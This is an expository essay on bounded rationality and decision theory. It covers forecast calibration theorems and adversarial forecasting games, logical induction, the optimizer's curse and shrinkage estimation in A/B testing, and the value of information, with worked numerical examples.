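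The proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities. When he says 30%, the error (the result, 1 or 0, minus 0.3) has an expected value of zero given everything he knows, including his earlier errors. He therefore doesn't expect to be too high or too low on average. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of *n* errors has a variance of at most 1/(4*n*). After 10,000 daily forecasts, the standard deviation of the average is at most half a percentage point, and it keeps shrinking as he makes more.

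This certainty has an awkward consequence. Suppose that every day the forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is as likely to exceed as not, and that for years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Anybody else would conclude that he guesses too low. But by his own probabilities each day was an independent 50% chance, so he has to put the record down to an astonishing run of luck. He can't coherently recalibrate either, because he had already seen the record when he made today's forecast. (Friedman's officials had never seen their scores, so for them a bad record was fresh evidence, which a coherent agent can use.)

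Dawid found this disturbing because miscalibration is common, and he thought an agent should never give probability zero to something that might realistically happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a diagnostic computer program, using them while they work and changing them when they stop working, even though changing them this way is incoherent.

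In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that a coherent forecaster has already settled how he would respond to every possible run of weather and every future discovery in meteorology, so no run of days should make him change that plan. But Kadane added that no human could write such a plan down. This removes most of the paradox for a resource-limited agent, because it never had the complete set of probabilities the theorem assumes. A bad record can reveal something the agent failed to take into account, and it makes sense to correct for that.

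The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because it only concerns the forecaster's beliefs. Kadane's example is a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated.

### An adversary that sees the forecast

Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. He supposed that the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, for instance 70% whenever the forecast is 20%. Over many days with a forecast of 20%, it then rains on about 70% of them.

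The philosopher Gordon Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simpler version, in which it snows if and only if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. Either the days with forecasts below 50% or the days with forecasts of 50% or more must continue forever, and the forecaster is badly wrong about any group that does, whatever method he uses. For example, if he forecasts 50% every day, it never snows.

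The adversary doesn't have to be malicious. Suppose an app gives the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when that probability is 50% or more. The bridge will then be jammed on days when the forecast is below 50% and clear on the other days.

Belot used the adversary to argue that Dawid's forecaster is arrogant. Imagine two players who take turns adding blocks of days to a single record of the weather. The first player writes whatever he likes. The second follows the adversary's rule until the average error on high-forecast days or on low-forecast days is at least 25 percentage points, and then stops. However long the first player's blocks are, she can make hers long enough, so the record never settles into calibration. Topologists call a property "typical" when a player can always force it in a game of this kind, so for every forecasting method the typical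 result is failure. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot objects that Bayesianism makes an agent certain of success at a task where it knows that failure is typical. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that this standard is self-defeating, because it would require extreme credences about long-run frequencies. In the game, one player can keep adding a very long stretch of snow and then an even longer stretch without any. The proportion of snowy days in a "typical" record therefore swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, which nobody should expect of the weather.

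Other philosophers have tried to describe Bayesian agents that can doubt their own success. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) finds that two of these proposals allow an agent to become ever more certain of a false hypothesis. *Pride and Probability*, a later reply to Belot, finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence is not typical.

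Belot's sense of "typical" is therefore a poor guide to what will happen, but part of his objection doesn't depend on it. Dawid's forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated forever, yet this could happen in an ordinary situation such as the bridge.

### Randomised forecasts

The adversary wins because it knows the forecast before it acts. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomise can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals repeatedly rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

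Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short version of the method. The forecaster divides the scale into equal ranges, say ten, and announces only their midpoints: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each midpoint he records how often it rained when he announced it. Then every day he follows two rules:

1. If the frequency of rain for some midpoint lies inside its range, he announces that midpoint. (A midpoint that he has never used counts as inside.)
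2. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring midpoints where the lower one has had too much rain and the upper one too little, and picks one of them at random.

When the first rule fails, such a pair always exists. The lowest range starts at 0%, so it can't have had too little rain, and the highest can't have had too much. Somewhere in between, the errors must switch from too much to too little.

Suppose he has announced 45% on 100 days, of which 60 were rainy, and 55% on another 100, of which 30 were rainy. The two ranges meet at 50%, which would be 50 rainy days in each group. The 45% days had 10 more than that, and the 55% days had 20 fewer. He picks each midpoint with probability proportional to the other one's error, so he announces 45% with probability 2/3 and 55% with probability 1/3.

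Now the adversary chooses the weather. If it rains, there is a 2/3 chance that the error of 10 grows to 10.5 and a 1/3 chance that the error of 20 shrinks to 19.5. If it stays dry, there is a 2/3 chance that the error of 10 shrinks to 9.5 and a 1/3 chance that the error of 20 grows to 20.5. The squares of the errors add to 500 today. Their expected sum tomorrow is 500.25 whether it rains or not, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

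Under either rule, the expected sum of squares rises by at most 1 a day. After *T* days it is at most *T*, so the errors are of the order of √*T* rainy days, a share of *T* that shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. The frequencies therefore end up inside their ranges or very close to them, and the forecaster can make the ranges as narrow as he likes.

The adversary may know the method, the whole record and even the odds of 2/3 and 1/3. The forecaster only has to hide which of the two numbers he drew until the adversary has chosen the weather. If the adversary knew the draw, it could send rain after every 45% and a dry day after every 55%, and both errors would grow. Foster points out that the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast, because the two numbers are so close.

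This doesn't help the bridge app, because drivers see the forecast before they choose a route. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, solve this problem by replacing ordinary calibration with "continuous" calibration. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%, while continuous calibration pools nearby forecasts. A forecaster can guarantee continuous calibration without randomising or hiding anything, although each forecast takes a harder calculation. For example, the app could alternate between forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%. There would be a jam after every 49.9% forecast and none after any 50.1% forecast, so jams would occur on half of the days with a forecast near 50%.

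None of these methods uses any knowledge of weather or traffic. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because the forecaster chooses each number to offset errors in his past record. He can therefore be calibrated but ignorant. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day when it rains every second day.

An agent that has access to an expert can do better by statistically recalibrating the expert's forecasts, updating the recalibration after every result. Each time the expert says 90%, for example, the agent announces how often the expert's earlier 90% claims came true. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe this as a way of gaining calibration without losing expertise. In the long run, whatever happens, the agent's Brier score is no worse than the expert's score minus the part due to miscalibration.

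### How long the guarantee takes

Hart found another proof, which also bounds how long calibration takes. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, he could reply well to it by working out the chance of rain each day and announcing it, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that a single randomised strategy does as well against every strategy the adversary could use. Hart showed that after *N*³ days this strategy has an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, where the error is the average gap between forecast and frequency. This bound falls to 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and to one point after a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

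At this rate, multiplying the number of days by 1,000 makes the guaranteed error 10 times smaller. The first improvement came in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), which gave a method whose error falls slightly faster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) studies how to do this with an efficient algorithm. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that 1,000 times as many days can make the guaranteed error at most about 26 times smaller. For a forecaster who accepts errors up to a fixed tolerance, any error beyond the tolerance can fall with the square root of the number of days, which makes it about 32 times smaller in this case. Gupta and Ramdas proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) that this rate is the best possible.

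These are worst cases, and ordinary weather isn't chosen to make forecasts wrong. By June 2019 the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had given a chance of about 10% to 107,962 events, and 9% of them had happened. Foster and Hart suggest that such records shouldn't surprise us, because calibration on yes-or-no questions is easy to achieve.

### Calibration and decisions

A calibrated forecast is useful because people can act on it without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was miscalibrated. The team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than the model's forecasts indicated. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

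Miscalibration harms an agent only when it changes the agent's choice. The bus costs €2, the taxi costs €20 and a missed train costs €60, so the traveller should take the taxi whenever the chance of a late bus is above 30%. If she hears "20%" on days when the bus is late half the time, she takes the bus at an average cost of €32, which is €12 more than the taxi. If the bus is late on only 25% of those days, the forecast is still wrong, but the bus is cheaper on average than the taxi.

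Decision theorists call this loss regret. Foster and Hart (2026) show that it equals the calibration score when the scoring rule comes from the traveller's own costs. They also prove that a forecaster who is calibrated in the ordinary sense is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. So anyone who acts on the forecasts will have regret that shrinks towards zero, whatever the decision, as long as the stakes are bounded.

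An agent with one decision to make doesn't need full calibration. It only has to check, for each act, that its average forecast on the days when it chooses that act matches how often the event happens on those days. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if forecasts pass these tests, then acting on them as if they were true gives the best worst-case result over all the possibilities consistent with the tests. The traveller needs two checks, one for bus days and one for taxi days. Suppose that her bus days are split equally between forecasts of 20% and 28%, and that the bus is late on 8% of the "20%" days and 40% of the "28%" days. Both the average forecast and the actual frequency are 24%, so the forecasts pass, and the bus costs her €16.40 a day on average, as predicted. But a taxi would have saved her an average of €6 on each "28%" day, and she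 would need a finer test to find that out.

The long-run guarantee helps least with rare disasters. It limits regret, but that limit grows with the stakes. Suppose a town has a 0.1% chance of a flood each day, a flood would cost €10 million, and a barrier costs €1,000 a day. The expected loss without the barrier is €10,000 a day, so the town should pay for it. A forecaster who says 0% every day has a calibration error of only 0.1 percentage points, but a town that relies on his forecasts won't pay for the barrier. By Hart's bound, it would take a billion days to guarantee an error that small.

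### Uncertainty about mathematics

Besides events it must wait to observe, such as tomorrow's weather, a limited agent is unsure of facts it could work out by thinking, such as Savage's remote digit of π. Dawid's forecaster can't be unsure of facts like that digit, because it is coherent, and a coherent agent is logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them and improves those probabilities over time.

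*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction as a stock market. Each claim is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credences are the prices, so at a credence of 50% it will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast (in "polynomial time", meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem). Each trader has a limit on how much it may risk. The reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits from it.

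A reasoner might have to price claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" about digits too far along for it to compute yet. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the reasoner kept pricing these claims at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each, pay out $1 on a tenth of them, and make an average of 20 cents a share for ever. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

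The same argument shows that the agent is calibrated in the limit. If claims priced at 80 cents kept turning out to be true 95% of the time, a trader could get rich by buying all of them. This holds for any group of claims that a fast program can pick out, if the proofs arrive soon enough. When they arrive very late, a trader reaches its risk limit while its bets are still unsettled, so the guarantee is weaker.

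Each day, the algorithm adds another trader to its list, limits the stakes, and pools all the orders. It then searches for prices at which the pool can make almost no profit however the claims turn out. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to vary smoothly with the price, much as pooling nearby forecasts smooths out the bridge app's record. The smoothness requirement also deals with a mathematical version of the adversary, a claim that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The price of that claim settles close to 50 cents.

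The algorithm is far too slow to use. The search gets harder as the list of traders grows, and it takes much more computing power than the traders have. The guarantee also has no deadline, so a trader may make a large profit before its gains stop, and the reasoner could misprice its first million claims. Savage's bettor can instead give each digit a credence of 10% and bet accordingly, without computing anything.

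## Why do the best-looking options disappoint?

An agent often estimates the values of several options and picks the one that looks best. Suppose its estimates are unbiased, meaning that many independent estimates of the same option would average out to its true value. The agent will still, on average, get less from the options it picks than it expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

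An option's true value here means the expected value the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. For example, a firm might pay consultants $50,000 to estimate a project's value, when a complete analysis would cost millions.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that this makes the winner's estimate too high on average. Let *W* be the winner's estimate and *w* its true value. Let *T* be the estimate of the truly best option, which the agent may not have picked, and *t* that option's true value. Then

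*W* − *w* ≥ *W* − *t* ≥ *T* − *t*.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than *t*, and the second because no estimate is higher than *W*. The errors don't affect which option is truly best, so that option's estimate is unbiased and *T* − *t* averages zero. The disappointment *W* − *w* therefore averages zero or more, and exactly zero only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate.

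Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Disappointment grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of €4 million it would average €3.4 million. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. With a standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

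Identical options are the worst case. If one option is much better than the rest, the agent will usually pick it for its merits. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, again with noise of 1, but an error in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right figures:

| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
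|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the agent picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time, but it still overestimates the option it picks by more than half the noise. This is because even the best option is more likely to be picked when its own error is positive.

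Errors that several estimates share cause less disappointment. Suppose a firm compares two equally good ways of developing an oil field, and each estimate is equally likely to be €1 million too high or €1 million too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is €0.5 million too high on average. If the errors come from a shared figure for the amount of oil, both estimates are too high or both are too low, and the average overestimate is zero. But the firm can also leave the oil in the ground. It is more likely to drill when the shared figure is too high, so when it does drill, its estimate is still too high on average.

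Averaging over many decisions doesn't help either. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an agent that will face one of many situations and choose between two options there. The agent might estimate the plan's value in advance by averaging the winning estimates from all the situations. The errors don't cancel, because winning estimates tend to be too high. If the two options are always equally good and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the plan looks 0.56 better on average than it is, however many situations the agent includes.

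Gelman stresses that the curse is an overestimate, not a bad decision. That is true when all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are noisier, the agent may also choose badly, because a noisier estimate is more likely to be far too high. The blogger titotal warns in *The best cause will disappoint you* that picking the highest estimate favours the more uncertain options.

### Shrinkage

Estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. They are unbiased if the estimates an option might receive average out to its true value. But the agent knows the estimate and wants the true value, so it needs calibrated estimates, meaning that the options it rates at 14 are worth 14 on average.

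Bayes' rule provides them. Suppose the true values of comparable options follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*. This is the agent's prior, its belief before it sees the estimate. An option with true value *μ* then gets an estimate *V* with noise *σ*. After the agent sees *V*, the probability density of *μ* is proportional to

exp[−(*μ* − *m*)²/2*τ*² − (*V* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²].

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (*μ* − *m*)/*τ*² = (*V* − *μ*)/*σ*². Solving for *μ* gives

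corrected value = *m* + *k*(*V* − *m*), where *k* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate towards the average of comparable cases, and moves it further the noisier it is.

Suppose comparable options average 5, with a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 10 with noise of 1, and option B has an estimate of 14 with noise of 4. For A, *k* is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so its corrected value is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. For B, *k* is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so its corrected value is 5 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24. The agent should choose A, although B's estimate was 4 higher. B would need an estimate above 17.5 to have the higher corrected value. B still has about a 31% chance of being the better option, so it may be worth running another study before choosing.

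If the agent's prior and noise model are right, shrinkage removes the curse. Each corrected value is the option's expected true value given everything the agent knows, so the agent should expect no disappointment on average, whichever option it picks. It doesn't need to deduct more for having compared a hundred options instead of three. If all the options have the same prior and noise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it.

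### Where the prior comes from

An agent with enough comparable options can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. When errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Subtracting the variance of the errors therefore gives roughly how much the true values vary.

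We can test this with an example from a reader of Muehlhauser's post. There are ten boxes of gold coins. The first is correctly labeled 50. Each of the other nine labels gives the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that trusts the labels will take the box marked 60. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so *k* is about 0.07 and the corrected value of the box marked 60 is 49.4. The agent should therefore take the box with 50 coins. The margin is narrow, and nine labels give only a rough estimate of the variance, but the choice is right because the reader had put 45 coins in each of the other boxes.

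Empirical Bayes works badly with only a few options, because the agent can't estimate their spread reliably. It lowers the estimate even for an option that really is far better than the others. It also can't detect an error that all the estimates share. If every project in a firm relies on the same inflated sales forecast, the average estimate is inflated, and shrinking towards that average leaves the inflation in place. To find it, the firm has to compare earlier estimates with what the projects earned.

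The agent also needs to know how noisy its estimates are. Suppose it is overconfident and believes B's noise is 2 instead of 4. It then gives B a corrected value of 11.2 and makes the wrong choice.

A badly wrong prior can bring the curse back in full. Suppose an agent wants the coin that is most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. It knows nothing about nine others, so it treats every possible bias as equally likely, but in fact all nine are fair. It tosses each of the nine twice. By Bayes' rule, a coin that comes up heads both times has an expected 75% chance of heads, so the agent prefers it to the 60% coin. At least one of the nine will do this 92.5% of the time, so the agent finds the best coin only 7.5% of the time, less often than if it had picked one of the ten at random. With more fair coins, it would do even worse. If it had believed that most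 coins are close to fair, two heads would hardly have changed its estimate.

### The wrong-way-reduction objection

Some agents have no comparable cases. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that shrinkage is usually unworkable in philanthropy because few programmes have rigorous measurements of their results and some causes are entirely new. For example, GiveWell's case for deworming children depended on follow-ups to a single study, in a population with much heavier infections than today's programmes usually treat.

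The analyst uses David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has, in this case a reliable prior. The analyst first guesses a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will emulate a human brain on a computer within the analyst's lifetime, then guesses 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. Correcting an uncertain estimate with a number like this only adds a second guess. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had suggested using intuition as a prior, without a formal calculation. The analyst thinks this is sensible but objects to calling it Bayesian, because the name implies a mathematical method that doesn't exist.

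A defender of shrinkage can reply that leaving the estimate alone is also a guess. It means setting *k* to 1, which is correct only if there is no noise or if the true values of comparable options are spread infinitely widely. An agent that does this assumes that a charity a million times better than average is just as likely as a typical one, which is less believable than almost any rough prior.

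The agent may also be able to choose without a precise prior. In the example of A and B, if comparable options have a standard deviation of 3, A is better whenever their average is below about 7.3. If their average is 5, A is better whenever their standard deviation is below about 4.2. If A is better under every prior the agent finds reasonable, the agent should choose A, even if it can't say whether A is worth 9.5 or 9. But if some reasonable priors favour B, as could easily happen when the agent's guesses differ by a factor of 100, the choice depends on which guess it uses. The objection is therefore strong against precise corrected values, but weaker against discounting uncertain estimates in general.

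The analyst recommends preferring options that look good under several different models, testing models where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject. Bed nets against malaria meet the first criterion because randomised trials, national trends and knowledge of how nets work all support them. This advice helps with the curse because averaging four estimates with independent errors halves the noise. But it isn't specific to the curse, since it would be just as good for an agent judging one option picked at random.

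Ben-Haim, who also asks where the prior comes from, offers a rule that doesn't need one. The agent decides what value it needs, as Simon's satisficer does, and picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its noise while its true value still meets that need. If the agent needs 8, option A's true value can fall short of its estimate by 2 times its noise and B's by only 1.5 times, so the agent picks A. If it needs 9, the figures are 1 and 1.25, so it picks B. The choice changes when the needed value is about 8.7, so the rule is useful only to an agent that knows what it needs.

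GiveWell adjusts for the optimizer's curse. But it acknowledges in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments are correct, because it typically doesn't observe the true values it would need to check them.

### Online experiments

Technology companies are in a better position to check. In an A/B test, a company shows some randomly chosen users a new version of a feature and the others the existing version, and launches the new version if it does well enough. A company that runs thousands of these tests can estimate a prior from its own records and repeat some of the tests to see whether its corrections were right.

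Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. They used each first result to predict the second. Without correction, the average error was 1.280 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12%, to 1.121 thousandths. Part of the remaining error must come from noise in the repeated experiments, which no correction of the first result can remove.

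Ordinary shrinkage lowered the estimates for some real successes too much, so the researchers designed a hybrid method that uses a wider prior when the observed effect is larger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. The hybrid turns 2 into 1.1 and 10 into 9.6. At Meta, the hybrid reduced the average error to 1.012, which is 21% below the uncorrected figure.

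The hybrid suits a company in which a few changes have very large effects. In simulations with enough such effects, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction. However, the hybrid also leaves a huge estimate almost unchanged when it comes from a fault in the data. The hybrid's 10% advantage over ordinary shrinkage needs confirmation elsewhere, because the researchers all worked at Meta, were testing their own method, and give no margin of error for the three averages.

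Mudd and colleagues also explain that if a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, shrinkage with a correct prior needs no further adjustment for selection. (Dawid, who proved the calibration theorem, argued in 1994 that this holds for Bayesians in general.) But shrinkage isn't enough if the company tests a single change ten times and estimates its effect using only the tests that the change passed, because the company has thrown away the other tests' evidence about that change.

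### Choosing the winner and stating its value

A company may want to launch the best version, or it may want to know how much the version it launches is worth. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that these goals call for different methods. Suppose two versions are truly worth 10 and 12, their estimates are 15 and 13, and the company launches the first. It has overestimated the version it launched by 5 and the best available value by 3. The difference of 2 is its regret, the amount it lost by launching the wrong version. In general,

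(estimate − winner's true value) − (estimate − best true value) = regret.

Regret depends only on which version the company launches, so correcting the winner's estimate afterwards can't reduce it. Some corrections increase regret. A company can remove the bias by choosing the winner with half of its data and estimating the winner's value with the other half, whose errors didn't affect the choice. But it then chooses with less data. Suppose two versions differ by 0.2 standard deviations of the individual results, and 50 users see each one. By Berman and colleagues' formula, the company picks the worse version about 16% of the time if it chooses with all the data, and about 24% if it chooses with half.

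Berman and colleagues compared the available corrections in simulations, with 20,000 runs per setting. When the versions were very different (0.8 standard deviations), the uncorrected estimate was best for nearly every purpose. When the versions were similar, cross-fitting was usually best at removing the average bias in the winner's estimate. Cross-fitting splits the data in half, picks a winner in each half, estimates that winner's performance from the other half, and averages the two estimates. Whenever the versions differed, the uncorrected results from the full data were best for picking the winner.

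They also ran simulations based on data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform, where many changes have no effect and others have small ones. Cross-fitting had the smallest average bias, and shrinkage had the lowest squared error. These results can differ because an estimate that is right on average can vary so much between experiments that a slightly biased one is usually closer to the truth.

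These results are compatible with the example of A and B, in which shrinkage reversed the choice. In the main simulations, both versions had the same number of users and equally variable results, so their estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage could do little to change their order. A company that had tested one version on far fewer users could still choose better by shrinking the estimates first.

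When a company already has a well-tested version, a new one has to beat it by enough to cover the cost of switching. Removing the bias from the estimate of the new version's performance usually makes that estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that the company may then be unable to tell whether the new version is better, and may fail to launch one that is.

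## How much is information worth before acting?

If a company's test hasn't shown whether a new version is better than the old one, the company can choose now or run the test for longer. A longer test costs money and delays the launch, so the company needs to know what the extra results would be worth.

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing, without deducting the cost of learning it. For example, the traveller paid an average of €14 a day without glancing at the bus stop and €10.40 with the glance, so the glance was worth €3.60. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in 1966. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* traces the idea to an unpublished 1949 RAND memorandum, which drew on suggestions by John von Neumann.

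### A town and its water supply

A town council has to decide whether to adopt a new water supply. Adopting it gains the town 10 if the supply is sound and loses 20 if it is unsound, while declining gives 0. The council's credence that the supply is sound is 0.8, so adopting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the council should adopt.

With perfect information, the council would know whether the supply is sound before choosing. With probability 0.8 it would learn that the supply is sound, adopt it and gain 10. Otherwise it would decline and get 0. Its expected utility would be 8 instead of 4 without it, so perfect information is worth 8 − 4 = 4. This gain comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which the council avoids a loss of 20.

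Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a sound supply passes a test 90% of the time and an unsound one fails it 90% of the time. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Fails | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

If the supply passes the test, the council's credence that it is sound rises to 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and adopting it is worth about 9.19. If the supply fails, the credence drops to 31% and adopting it would be worth −10.77, so the council declines. The council's expected utility is 0.74 × 9.19 = 6.8 with the test and 4 without it, so the test is worth 2.8.

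No test can be worth more than perfect information, because a council that knew the truth could do at least as well as one that had only a test result. The council can therefore reject any study that costs more than 4 without checking its accuracy.

### What overconfidence does to the value

The expected gain and expected loss from adopting are equal at a credence of 2/3, so the council should adopt whenever its credence is higher. Suppose it is overconfident and starts with a credence of 0.97. A failed test would lower this only to 0.78, which is still above 2/3. The council would adopt whether the test passed or failed, so it values the test at 0. It would value perfect information at only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6.

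If 80% of supplies like this one are sound, the overconfident council loses 2.8 on average by not testing. A free test wouldn't help, because the council would ignore a failing result.

The council doesn't have to be as confident as 97% for this to happen. For any credence *p* above 2/3, the test matters only when the supply fails it. Declining then saves 20 if the supply is unsound and gives up 10 if it is sound, so the test is worth

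20 × 0.9(1 − *p*) − 10 × 0.1*p* = 18 − 19*p*,

or zero if this is negative. A council at 90% values the test at 0.9, and one above about 95% values it at nothing. Underconfidence has the opposite effect: a council at 70% would pay up to 4.7 for a test that is really worth 2.8.

When the NATO officials Friedman surveyed gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, they were right only 58% of the time. If the council were that badly calibrated, it would pay at most 0.9 for the test. But the test would be worth 18 − 19 × 0.58, or about 7, because without it the council would adopt a supply it should decline. Overconfidence can last this way, because an overconfident agent skips inquiries that might have corrected it.

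### Costs, delay and sample size

Before paying for a test, the council can ask what it would do after a pass and after a fail. If it would do the same thing either way, and no further tests are possible, the test is worth nothing.

If the result could change the choice, the council has to subtract the cost, including the cost of delay. Suppose the test takes a year, and a sound supply that arrives a year late is worth 9 instead of 10. The council's expected utility with the test is then 0.72 × 9 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.08, so the test is worth only 2.08 before the laboratory's fee. If the wait reduced the value of a sound supply to less than about 6.1, the council should adopt at once. (Waiting before an act that nobody can undo raises further questions.)

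The value of several tests together isn't the sum of their separate values. The table gives the value of ordering several tests at once, if each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent. The last column gives that value minus a price of 0.4 per test.

| Tests | Value | Added by the last test | Value after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.36 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 3.66 | 0.50 | 2.46 |
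| 4 | 3.76 | 0.10 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 0.14 | 1.90 |

Three tests are better for the council than one, even though the second adds only 0.36, which is less than it costs. The usual rule for choosing a sample size, which is to add observations until the next one costs more than it is worth, would therefore stop the council too early, at one test. When a supply passes one test and fails another, the results cancel and the council is back at 80%, so with two tests it declines only after two fails. The third test helps because it breaks these ties.

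The council should therefore compare the totals. The usual rule is safer with larger samples. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) cites a proof by Moscarini and Smith that the value of one more independent observation eventually falls as the sample grows.

### Why a little information may be worth nothing

The same problem appears when the council chooses how accurate a single test should be. At a credence of 0.8, a test that is right with probability *a* in either case is worth 12*a* − 8, or zero if this is negative:

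| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4 |

Raising the test's accuracy from 50%, which is a coin toss, to 67% gains the council nothing, because it would still adopt after a fail. Each percentage point above 67% is worth 0.12.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information often has a marginal value of zero. This holds when there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible results, the information improves smoothly from nothing, and a little information changes the agent's best act only a little.

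This applies even to an agent that can adjust its act by any amount. Suppose a factory manager chooses how much to produce and loses money in proportion to the square of the gap between output and demand. A weak signal about demand leads him to adjust output slightly, but he had already chosen the output he estimated to be best, and small changes from there make almost no difference to his expected loss. A signal half as strong leads to half the adjustment and a quarter of the gain, so as a signal gets weaker, its value falls faster than its strength.

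Chade and Schlee explain that the result can fail when the agent starts with more than one best act. For example, a council with a credence of exactly 2/3 is indifferent between adopting and declining, so even a slightly informative test is worth something to it. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition under which the first small amount of information is worthless whatever the agent's preferences are. The condition depends only on how the information improves as its amount increases.

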